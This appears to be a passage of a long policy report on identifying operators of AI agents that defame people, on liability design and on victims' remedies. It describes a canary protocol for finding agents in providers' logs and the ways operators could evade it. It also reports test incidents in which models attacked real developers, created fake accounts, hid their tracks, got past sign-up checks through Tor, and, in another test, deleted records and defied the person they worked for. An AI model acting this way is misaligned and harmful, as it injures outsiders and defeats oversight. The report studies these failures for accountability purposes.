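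Agents often run on rented machines, so an IP address in the host's log may lead to a cloud company rather than a home. This can help, because cloud companies usually charge customers and keep billing records. But the address may lead only to a privacy service that keeps no logs, or to a connection that many people share. In 2005 the Delaware judges could assume that an internet provider assigned each address to one subscriber at a time. Now many providers, especially mobile ones, have many customers share one address. To tell them apart, a provider needs the exact time and the port number, and the host may not have recorded the port number.

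The law also limits what a civil subpoena can obtain. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, lets email companies give private litigants account records but generally not the contents of messages, even under a civil subpoena. The nurse could learn who opened the agent's Gmail account, but Google could not give her the emails in it without the account holder's consent. It is unclear whether the statute also covers prompts sent to a model provider. If it does, the provider could name its customer but could not hand over the drafts of the accusation. She could demand the operator's own copies after identifying and serving the operator. Police can get message contents with a warrant, which is a good reason to report serious harassment to them as well.

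A state court's subpoena normally has no force in another state, though nearly every state now has a simple procedure for reissuing one.

Even a name may not be enough to prove who ran the agent. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner could not sue someone merely because the person's internet connection had been used to share a film. Several people had access to that connection. An unmasking order against an internet provider gives the nurse the name of whoever pays the bill. She would still need evidence linking that person to the agent, such as model-provider records in the same name.

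### Deadlines and foreign operators

The nurse may have only a year to sue for defamation, and filing against "John Doe" within that time doesn't always preserve the claim against the real operator. Federal rules let a claimant correct a mistake about a defendant's identity after the deadline, but most federal appeals courts have held that not knowing a name isn't a mistake. California lets a claimant who sued in time and genuinely didn't know the defendant's name add it later, and allows three years from filing to serve the papers. The choice of court can determine whether identifying the operator after the deadline is still useful.

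An operator abroad is easier to identify if American companies hold the records, because a US court can order those companies to disclose them. If the host or internet provider is foreign, the nurse may have to send a formal request through that country's courts, and its privacy law may forbid disclosure. Even if she finds the operator, she might be unable to enforce a judgment.

Foreign victims can use American courts to identify posters. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782, lets people involved in foreign legal proceedings ask for evidence held in the United States. Victims in Japan have often used it to get account records from California companies such as Google.

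### The English Norwich Pharmacal order

An English court can order someone to disclose a wrongdoer's identity without the victim first suing an unnamed defendant. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1973 decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Norwich Pharmacal owned a patent on a chemical that others were importing without permission. The customs authority knew who the importers were but would not name them. The Lords held that anyone who gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, must help the victim by revealing the wrongdoer's identity.

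The applicant must show that a wrong was arguably committed, that they need the information to act on that wrong, and that the respondent is likely to have the information and was involved in the wrong rather than merely a witness to it. The host that published the page about the nurse was clearly involved. A provider whose model generated the words should also count as involved, but the nurse would need some reason to think that the agent had used that provider's model.

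English judges also refuse to identify people over trivial remarks. In *Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves* (2007), a football club and its directors wanted the names of fans who had criticised them on an online forum. The judge ordered disclosure for the more serious allegations but refused it for posts that were little more than jokes or abuse. A judge might similarly order disclosure over the invented details in the MJ Rathbun post but not over the remarks about Shambaugh's ego.

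The applicant usually pays the respondent's costs, following *Totalise v Motley Fool* (2001), and can try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. Since October 2022, English rules have allowed victims to seek these orders against companies abroad to identify a defendant. A company with no assets or staff in England may still ignore the order, and the victim would then need help from a court where the company operates.

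### How long it takes and how often it works

Nobody appears to publish figures on how often defamation victims identify anonymous posters, or what it costs them. The well-known cases were slow because someone opposed disclosure. Dendrite waited six months for the trial judge's decision and lost its appeal almost 14 months after filing. The Cahills' case took 11 months. If the operator never answered, the victim would avoid most of that delay, but each company in the chain can still take weeks.

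In 2007 two women sued dozens of pseudonymous posters who had abused them on AutoAdmit, a discussion site popular with law students. A federal judge rejected one poster's attempt to block a subpoena, and the women's lawyers identified some of the others, but not all. Gleicher used the same case to show how a single standard for such subpoenas would work.

Copyright owners use the method on a much larger scale. Strike 3 Holdings, which owns pornographic films, has filed thousands of Doe lawsuits against people accused of sharing them illegally. One subpoena to an internet provider usually yields a customer's name because most of those people used their home connections. An operator who ran an agent from a home connection would be about as easy to find. One who used a privacy service, a throwaway email address and a stolen card might not be found.

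### How investigators traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, because investigators can combine platform records, financial trails and court orders until they reach the operator. Shambaugh, by contrast, wrote in his first post that finding the owner of an agent like MJ Rathbun was impossible. The paper does identify a problem of scale, since every incident needs its own slow investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents much faster than investigators can trace them.

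The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to trace an AI agent, even for a victim with plenty of evidence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the attack. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and gone to the police. On 16 July it still didn't know which model had driven the attack, or whether that model came from a provider or ran on the attacker's own machines.

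OpenAI's August technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in an internal test of its models' hacking ability. Investigators found that the agents in this test had been storing files in an account at another company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

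The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the companies made the connection in a day because OpenAI was investigating its own agents and shared what it found. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have shared that information.

This case supports the claim that investigators can solve single incidents, at least when large companies cooperate. It is weaker evidence of what a nurse with one web page and no forensic team could do. The evidence that tracing cannot keep up with demand is also indirect. Chocron and colleagues compare tracing to the handling of software vulnerability reports, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and left the US agency that analyses them with a growing backlog. They do not count attempts to trace agents.

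### Planting a signal for the model provider to find

Chocron and colleagues argue that the evidence is split between the victim and the model provider, and that neither can connect it alone. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The provider sees the account and the text that passes through the model, but not what the agent does with that text. Their protocol links the two with a canary, a piece of text that the agent reads and the provider later searches for in its logs.

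For the page about the nurse, it would work like this:

1. **Inject.** An authorised body, such as the police or the host's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it, perhaps in an email to the address on its blog.
2. **Request.** The authority notes when the agent read the message and sends the canary to each participating model provider, with a short time window on either side of that moment.
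3. **Search.** The provider checks the text that customers' agents sent to its models during the window. It shows the authority nothing from unrelated sessions. A session is one connected series of exchanges with a model, such as a conversation.
4. **Return.** The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can then warn or suspend an account, or disclose the customer's identity if a court orders it.

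The nurse cannot start this search herself. Chocron and colleagues would restrict requests to authorised bodies and keep a record of each one, because otherwise people could use the system to unmask their critics. The protocol also works only if providers agree to run the searches and keep their logs long enough.

**Exact-text canaries.** The simplest canary is a string that appears nowhere else, such as an invented case number. In the experiments, the search recovered every reference code that had reached a model unchanged. Placement matters because text is often shortened or cleaned up before an agent reads it. In one test, a second model processed web pages to remove tracking codes before the agent saw them. Codes in file names still reached the agent 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in hidden page metadata.

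The authority may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage will work if it is unique within the window. Shambaugh's comment closing the request would probably have qualified, because the agent's log quotes it. A provider could have searched for those words in the minutes after he posted them.

Defamation cases allow an even simpler search. Providers' logs record what a model writes as well as what it reads, so a provider could search them for the published accusation. This would fail if the operator had another model rewrite the text, or if the logs had expired. But it would probably be the quickest way to find a careless operator, and it works even if the agent never reads another message.

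A determined operator can destroy a canary that relies on an exact string by using a program to rewrite everything the agent receives before it reaches the model provider. Rewriting tends to preserve meaning and style, so the authority can use a meaning-based canary, whose signal is a property of the content, such as the writer's emotional state or the layout of a web page.

A single property, such as anger, can't identify a session, because many people write angry messages. The authority therefore draws several properties at random from a longer list, keeps the selection secret, and has a model work them into the text. A session matches if the provider's software detects enough of them. In the conversation experiment, the list had 30 properties. One version of the test used five and required at least three for a match.

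Even an operator who knows the whole list of 30 properties does not know which five to remove, and must remove at least three of those five to prevent a match. Suppose the operator can remove any property perfectly but has to choose in advance. Removing 15 properties defeats the search exactly half the time, and removing 20 defeats it about 81% of the time. The operator must remove 28 to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing many of them should also make the agent worse at its job.

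### How reliable the search is

The researchers tested the meaning-based version on web pages, conversations and an agent that solved hacking exercises. The table shows the results when each marked session had five properties. A match required three of the five in conversations and four in the other two settings. Rephrasing means rewriting everything without knowing the list of properties, while targeted rewriting means looking for the listed properties and changing them.

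| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The search works well against operators who don't try to evade it. It is weakest in conversations, the setting most like a harassment campaign. A short message may show a property in only one sentence, which is easy to rewrite, whereas a web page shows its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so the purpose is still visible after one of these is changed.

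Using more properties makes evasion harder. With nine in each conversation, targeted rewriting only reduced recovery from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scammer's agent needs those details to keep a conversation going, but an agent that sends insults could ignore the replies. The argument that evasion interferes with the agent's task is therefore weaker for harassment than for fraud.

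The experimental data also differed from a real provider's logs. A small model generated the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises came from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Each false match points to an innocent customer. Suppose 10,000 sessions were active in the window and one belonged to the agent. At the conversation setting in the table, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 innocent candidates. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter version, which uses nine properties and requires a match on at least six. It wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked conversations and found 79% of marked ones. That would leave about 20 innocent candidates and a 21% chance of missing the agent's session. Someone picked at random from that list would have less than a 4%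 chance of being the operator.

A second round with a new secret draw could shorten the list. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, an average of 0.04 innocent sessions (20 × 0.002) would match both times, and the right session would do so 62% of the time (0.79 × 0.79). If the authority instead kept every session that matched at least once, the list would include the right one about 96% of the time, but also about 40 innocent ones.

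In practice, errors in the two rounds are unlikely to be independent. A customer whose messages resemble the canary once may do so again, and an operator whose software removes the signal in the first round will probably remove it in the second. The second round also requires the agent to read another message. A large provider could also have far more than 10,000 active sessions. With a million, the stricter version would wrongly match about 2,000 sessions in the first round.

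For a published accusation, a provider could search the candidates' sessions for the one that produced it. This would quickly clear most innocent customers, but it would also mean searching their private conversations. A match on its own should justify only that check. A judge should not order a provider to name 20 customers just because one of them may have run the agent.

### Operators who would still escape

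An agent may use models from several companies, as MJ Rathbun did, according to its operator. The authority would then have to ask every likely provider, and some might not participate. Agents usually send a model the earlier part of a conversation along with each new message, so a provider whose model is first used late in the conversation may still receive the whole canary. But if each model receives only a fragment, there may be no single log with enough of the canary to count as a match. The authority also can't rely on the agent's description of itself to decide which provider to ask. Arbel and colleagues warn against assuming that Anthropic was behind an attack because the agent involved called itself Claude.

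Criminals steal the digital keys that give paying customers access to models, so a matching account may belong to a customer whose key the operator stole. The provider can close the account and may have the thief's IP address, but the nurse would then have to start again from that address.

The protocol does not cover open-weight models that operators run on their own machines, because no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues think this leaves out relatively few serious cases, since even criminals want the best models, which usually belong to providers. They cite espionage and hacking campaigns that used commercial models.

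The best open-weight models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The largest open models need expensive hardware, and many people pay a company to run them, which again leaves logs. But a smaller model on a home computer could invent a story about a nurse, so an operator who wanted to avoid providers' logs would give up very little capability.

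Registration would still help if the operator complied. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a July 2026 proposal for identifying agents in China, notes that people can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail "and still have no defendant". Without an ID, the nurse would have to trace the operator through the account that published the page. If the account's owner signed in even once from a home connection, the host's log might lead to them.

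## Would liability lead developers to build safer agents?

An operator who expects to stay hidden has little financial reason to supervise an agent. The odds of being traced therefore affect how operators behave before any harm occurs, as well as what a victim can do afterwards. Supporters of liability hope to influence developers in the same way. A model provider that had to pay for the damage its customers' agents caused might build safer agents.

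### The cost of care and the chance of paying

In the standard economic account, a company takes a precaution when it expects the precaution to save more in damages than it costs. Those expected damages depend on how much harm victims suffer and on the chance that a victim finds the company, sues and wins.

Suppose that checking agents' posts before publication costs $200,000 a year and prevents ten false posts a year, each of which would do $50,000 of harm. The check is worth having because it prevents $500,000 of harm for $200,000. But a party that considers only its own costs will buy it only if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm in at least 40% of cases.

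| Who pays | Damages the check would save them | Is the $200,000 check worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| A party that pays in 40% of cases | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| An operator who pays in 5% of cases | $25,000 | No |
| A provider that pays in the 95% of cases where nobody finds the operator | $475,000 | Yes |

At 5%, nobody buys the check, and society is $300,000 a year worse off than it could be. Making the provider pay whenever no operator is found reverses this result by giving the provider reason to buy the check. This assumes, optimistically, that victims can always identify the provider and win, but the provider would still have reason to buy the check if victims succeeded against it in about 42% of those cases.

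Courts could also restore the incentive by raising damages. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should multiply damages to make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape. If victims catch one operator in 20, each operator caught would pay 20 times the harm, or $1 million for a post that did $50,000 of harm. American law leaves little room for this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. *Gertz* also bars punitive damages in defamation cases on matters of public concern unless the plaintiff proves actual malice.

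Few hobbyists could pay $1 million. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. People who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own.

Suppose reviewing an agent's posts costs its operator $600 a year in time and cuts the yearly chance of a $50,000 libel from 4% to 2%. The review prevents $1,000 of expected harm a year, so a careful person would do it. But an operator who owns only $5,000 can't lose more than that, so the review would save them at most $100 a year, even if victims always found operators and won. The best economic reason for making a wealthier company share the liability is that an agent lets someone with almost no money do expensive damage to a stranger.

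### How liability can overshoot

The check might also block lawful posts. Suppose it stops warnings, criticism and ordinary news worth $400,000 a year to writers and readers. The check would then cost society $600,000 a year and prevent only $500,000 of harm, so society would be better off without it. The provider would still install it, because writers and readers bear the extra $400,000. It would decide against the check only if it expected to lose more than $275,000 a year in business from annoyed customers.

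A provider might even reject a better check. Suppose a narrower check also costs $200,000 but holds back only specific accusations against named people. It prevents eight of the ten false posts and blocks lawful posts worth $50,000. Society would gain $150,000 from the narrow check but lose $100,000 from the broad one. A provider that pays in 95% of cases would still choose the broad check, because with the narrow one it would owe $95,000 for the two false posts that got through.

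This is the over-removal argument against host liability in economic terms. Nobody has measured the real figures for AI agents, and a small change in them could reverse the result.

### Designs for liability

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the problem economists study when one person delegates work to another, who may know more and want something different. The usual remedies are to design incentives, monitor the work and punish breaches. Kolt argues that these may fail for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support both visibility into what agents do and liability for it. In the invented example, neither achieves much alone, because visibility would raise the share of cases in which somebody pays, while liability sets how much they pay.

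A court applying a negligence rule can do similar arithmetic. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By that test, a provider that skipped the $200,000 check would be negligent unless the court also counted the $400,000 loss from blocking lawful posts. A well-informed court could therefore avoid the overshoot.

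Shavell also showed that negligence works better than strict liability when people have limited assets. An operator who takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, but a strictly liable operator still pays if a libel gets through. The $600 review is therefore worth doing under negligence if the operator has at least $15,000 in assets, but under strict liability only if the operator has at least $30,000.

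Negligence has two weaknesses. A court needs evidence of which precautions were reasonable, which the claimant in *Walters* lacked, and a developer that meets the standard has no financial reason to improve on it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make companies liable for certain harms even if they had been careful. He would also require insurance, and allow punitive damages without proof of malice when a smaller accident revealed a risk of a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. A strictly liable developer has reason to look for safeguards that a court would never think of, and to consider whether to let agents publish without supervision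 at all.

Weil's proposal for strict liability suits defamation less well than catastrophes, because *Gertz* generally requires at least negligence. Strict liability might suit the maintainer who received 400 messages over a weekend, because her complaint is mainly about conduct. But it would also make the provider pay for every harmful post that got past a sensible filter, which would encourage providers to use the broad check.

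A narrower design makes the provider liable only when nobody can identify the operator. The provider would then have a reason to know its customers and keep its logs, because naming the operator would end its own liability. But this design could also weaken the provider's incentive to make agents safer. Suppose that stricter identity verification let victims find 70% of operators. The provider would pay in only 30% of cases, or $150,000 a year, and would save money by dropping the $200,000 check. If most of the identified operators had few assets, victims would get little compensation and the posts would continue. A better version would also make the provider pay when the operator could not. Either version would reward providers for identifying more of their customers, which creates risks for anonymous speakers.

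In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Government would authorise and oversee these bodies. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

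Certification could require precautions that help people like the nurse, such as keeping logs and cooperating with searches for an agent's account. But if an operator deliberately used a certified company's model to defame her and then vanished, she might have no one to sue. Ball designed the scheme mainly for physical harm and loss of property, so a legislature could exclude defamation claims from the protection. It would also have to decide whether an attack the operator never requested counts as misuse by the customer.

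Developers will also join the safe harbour only if its protection is worth more than it costs. A company that expects to pay $25,000 a year in damages won't spend $200,000 on a safeguard to avoid them. The safe harbour will therefore attract developers only if they face a serious risk of liability without it.

Compulsory insurance would cover damages that operators can't pay. An insurer could also charge more for an agent that publishes without approval. But premiums would reflect expected claims, so if the insurer expected victims to succeed in 5% of cases, it would have no more reason to require the $200,000 check than the operator had to buy it. The state would also need a way to detect uninsured agents, which would again call for registration.

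Insurance can make people less careful too. In a 2004 paper, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault rules that limited drivers' liability. They found that both the spread of insurance and the no-fault rules led to more traffic deaths. This is evidence that liability influences behaviour and that insurance weakens the effect, although drivers also have their own safety to think about. Insurers may also be unwilling to cover AI agents. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

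### What Anthropic told investors

Liability can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer thinks it might have to pay. Anthropic disclosed this risk to prospective investors in 2026, warning in its prospectus of legal claims from customers and users over the actions of rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026).

Anthropic said that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate", according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The prospectus lists questions that courts have yet to settle, including whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when those actions legally bind the person or organisation that deployed the agent.

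A liability cap in a contract, like the disclaimer in an open-source licence, would not normally bind the nurse. The provider might have a right to recover its losses from the customer, but that right is worthless if the customer gave a false name. A provider therefore has less control over its liability to injured strangers than over its liability to its own customers.

Anthropic's disclosure of possible claims is weak evidence that liability is making agents safer. Companies that sell shares have to describe possible risks, and their lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The disclosure shows that Anthropic takes possible claims seriously enough to disclose them, but not that it added a safeguard because of them.

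Regulators have not taken a clear position on who would be liable. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw.

### The agent that invented supporters

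Liability might lead developers to require approval before an agent posts about a named person, train models to refuse, keep better logs, or give operators and providers a quick way to stop an agent. It might also lead hosts to check more carefully who opens accounts. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on how well these safeguards work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report attributes 17 of the 19 such actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

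*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run. After failing to solve the exercise as intended, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, so it looked for a project from which that machine might download software. It chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It researched the maintainers, submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press one of them to accept it. After someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

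The agent didn't defame anyone, as far as AISI's account shows. But without being told to deceive anyone, it researched a volunteer and invented people to apply pressure, tactics that would make a harassment campaign hard to trace.

AISI ran the exercise under unusual conditions, allowing internet access and switching off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of the 43 runs it attempted. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the exercise within its limits. AISI found the same kind of behaviour in other runs with correct instructions.

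In a further account published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says that the attack caused no real-world harm. The run exposed a serious fault in a model, but a victim who has lost nothing usually has little to sue for, which limits what damages can do. Even Weil's punitive damages require that someone has already suffered a smaller harm.

### How well the safeguards work

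The simplest evidence for human approval is that a person stopped the malicious code. However, that person was the code's recipient, and AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. No published test appears to have measured how many false posts an approval rule would stop. Operators who dislike interruptions might approve everything, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask. A developer could make approval the default for posts that name someone, but the owner of an open-source program can remove the rule.

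The software would have to enforce approval, because written instructions alone are unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report, describes simulated replays of the incident. The researchers edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

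When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 separately, it often said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With about four pieces of added evidence, this became its more common answer. A developer could therefore have a separate copy of the model check whether a draft accuses a real person of something unproven. But the check should not rely on the agent's explanation, because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional, such as that the project contained a file meant for AI coding tools. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

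The researchers also tested refusal by building 100 simulated hacking exercises and measuring how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic makes the models called Claude, Opus or Mythos, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
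| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, and Constantin reports that Anthropic's own replays found the same trend. But the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not very reassuring either, since the model usually stopped because of obstacles rather than because it recognised the harm.

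AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model created fake identities to deceive developers and took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In 89% of runs in the later tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might behave differently when it believes its targets are real.

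Refusal is also inconsistent within a single model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which calls the MJ Rathbun attack a warning sign, describes tests in which GPT-5.5 was put in charge of a fictional company founder's laptop. In one run, it sent investors a misleading figure and deleted a record of a payment to the founder, but refused to falsify board minutes. In another, it refused to send the figure. In a third, it passed the founder's records to a lawyer and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A developer that responded to liability by training models to protect outsiders above all else might get more behaviour like that in the third run, which operators would reasonably dislike. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so these runs do not show how common such failures are.

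After incidents in which its models reached the internet during hacking tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. A company can therefore search records on a very large scale if it has kept them. But four known cases are a small test of how many incidents such a search misses, and finding a false claim about a person may also be harder than finding a web address.

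Account checks stop some attempts by AI agents to open accounts, but hosts have to run these checks, so making developers liable would not directly improve them. In some simulated runs, Mythos 5 gave up after failing to get past a captcha, a puzzle designed to keep software from opening accounts. In the real incident, it got past GitHub's sign-up checks by using a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

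A stop control helps only if someone notices the problem and uses it. AISI shut down every run and isolated the machines within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and is now adding some. An operator may also fail to use the control, as with MJ Rathbun, so a provider may need to act on credible complaints itself.

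All these tests involved hacking, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence on how far the results apply elsewhere. The tests also don't isolate the effect of liability. Anthropic's models improved within months even though no court had ordered the company to pay a victim, so reputation, customers' demands or the company's own aims may have been enough. OpenAI faced much the same legal uncertainty, but its newer model did worse.

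### What liability did in other industries

Studies of other industries have found that liability has mixed effects on safety. Small aircraft are one of the better-studied examples. American manufacturers blamed lawsuits for a collapse in production in the 1980s, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna later resumed production. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok reported in 2012 that accidents became less likely once a plane passed the age limit, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

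That finding supports leaving some liability with operators, who control how an agent is used much as pilots control how a plane is flown. But taking liability away from developers would not have the same effect, because a careless pilot may die in a crash, while a careless operator is not harmed when an agent defames someone else.

Evidence from medicine suggests that a clear rule about what a careful developer does, such as requiring approval for posts about named people, may matter more than the size of the awards. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found in 2016 that the quality of treatment appeared to improve where states began holding doctors to higher clinical standards. Caps on damages did not appear to make it worse. In a 2019 study of US military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue, Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care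 by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that doctors do some things mainly to avoid lawsuits. Developers might similarly add broad checks that block lawful posts.

Liability has also driven useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop selling it, and prices rose sharply. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that moved most claims to a no-fault compensation scheme.

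The closest example for online speech is FOSTA, a 2018 law that removed part of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of Congress passing the bill, saying it could not take the legal risk. Shortly afterwards, the FBI seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that much of the market had moved to sites hosted abroad, where investigators found it harder to get evidence.

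Model providers could react as Craigslist did, by forbidding customers to run agents that publish without supervision. Such a rule would probably have prevented the attack on Shambaugh if the operator had obeyed it. But operators who wanted to keep publishing could switch to open-weight models, whose safeguards, Ball notes, users can often remove at little cost.

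## What can a victim obtain when no defendant is found?

Some operators will stay out of reach, however strict the liability rules are. Their victims may still want to get the post removed, correct what people believe, stop the agent or recover money. Without a defendant, they can often get the post removed but can almost never recover money.

### Removal under the host's own rules

The quickest step is to complain to the host. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that is "libelous, defamatory, or fraudulent" or that harasses someone, and its *Bullying and Harassment* policy prohibits "targeted personal attacks". GitHub has full discretion to delete content or close an account. The nurse could complain under these rules without proving fault or knowing who ran the agent.

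Shambaugh might have done better under these rules than in court, because a post can be a personal attack even if every sentence is opinion. But the harassment policy doesn't necessarily cover criticism of public figures or projects, and the agent presented its post partly as criticism of how matplotlib treats AI contributors.

The rules on accounts offer a second ground for complaint. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, effective 27 April 2026, require a human to create every account, including the machine accounts that GitHub allows for automated tasks. If an agent opened its own account, GitHub could therefore close it without deciding whether the agent's posts were true. This ground is weaker if a human opened the account, and free accounts do not require a real name.

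None of these policies sets a deadline for GitHub to deal with defamation. GitHub has a detailed removal procedure, but its *Private Information Removal Policy* limits that procedure to security risks such as exposed passwords. Under the procedure, GitHub doesn't automatically disable forks, which are copies of a project that other users have made. If it handles defamation complaints the same way, the nurse would have to find and report each copy of the agent's blog.

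In the EU, a victim can also go to a certified dispute body if a larger platform rejects their complaint. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Removal can also destroy evidence, so Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account's activity was the only evidence outsiders could check, and it supported his version of events. The nurse would gain nothing from a permanent public page calling her a thief, so she could instead ask GitHub to take the page down and keep a private copy for a court.

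### Default judgments and *Hassell v. Bird*

If the host refuses, the nurse could seek a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. American courts are generally reluctant to enter a final judgment against a Doe whom nobody has identified or served with the court papers, but some have been flexible about service. In 2022, for example, a New York court let a cryptocurrency company serve unknown thieves by sending a digital token to their wallet.

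Even a default judgment might not get the page removed. In *Hassell v. Bird*, a San Francisco lawyer, Dawn Hassell, sued a former client, Ava Bird, over reviews on Yelp. Bird did not respond, and the trial judge awarded Hassell more than $500,000 and ordered Yelp to remove the reviews, although Hassell hadn't sued Yelp.

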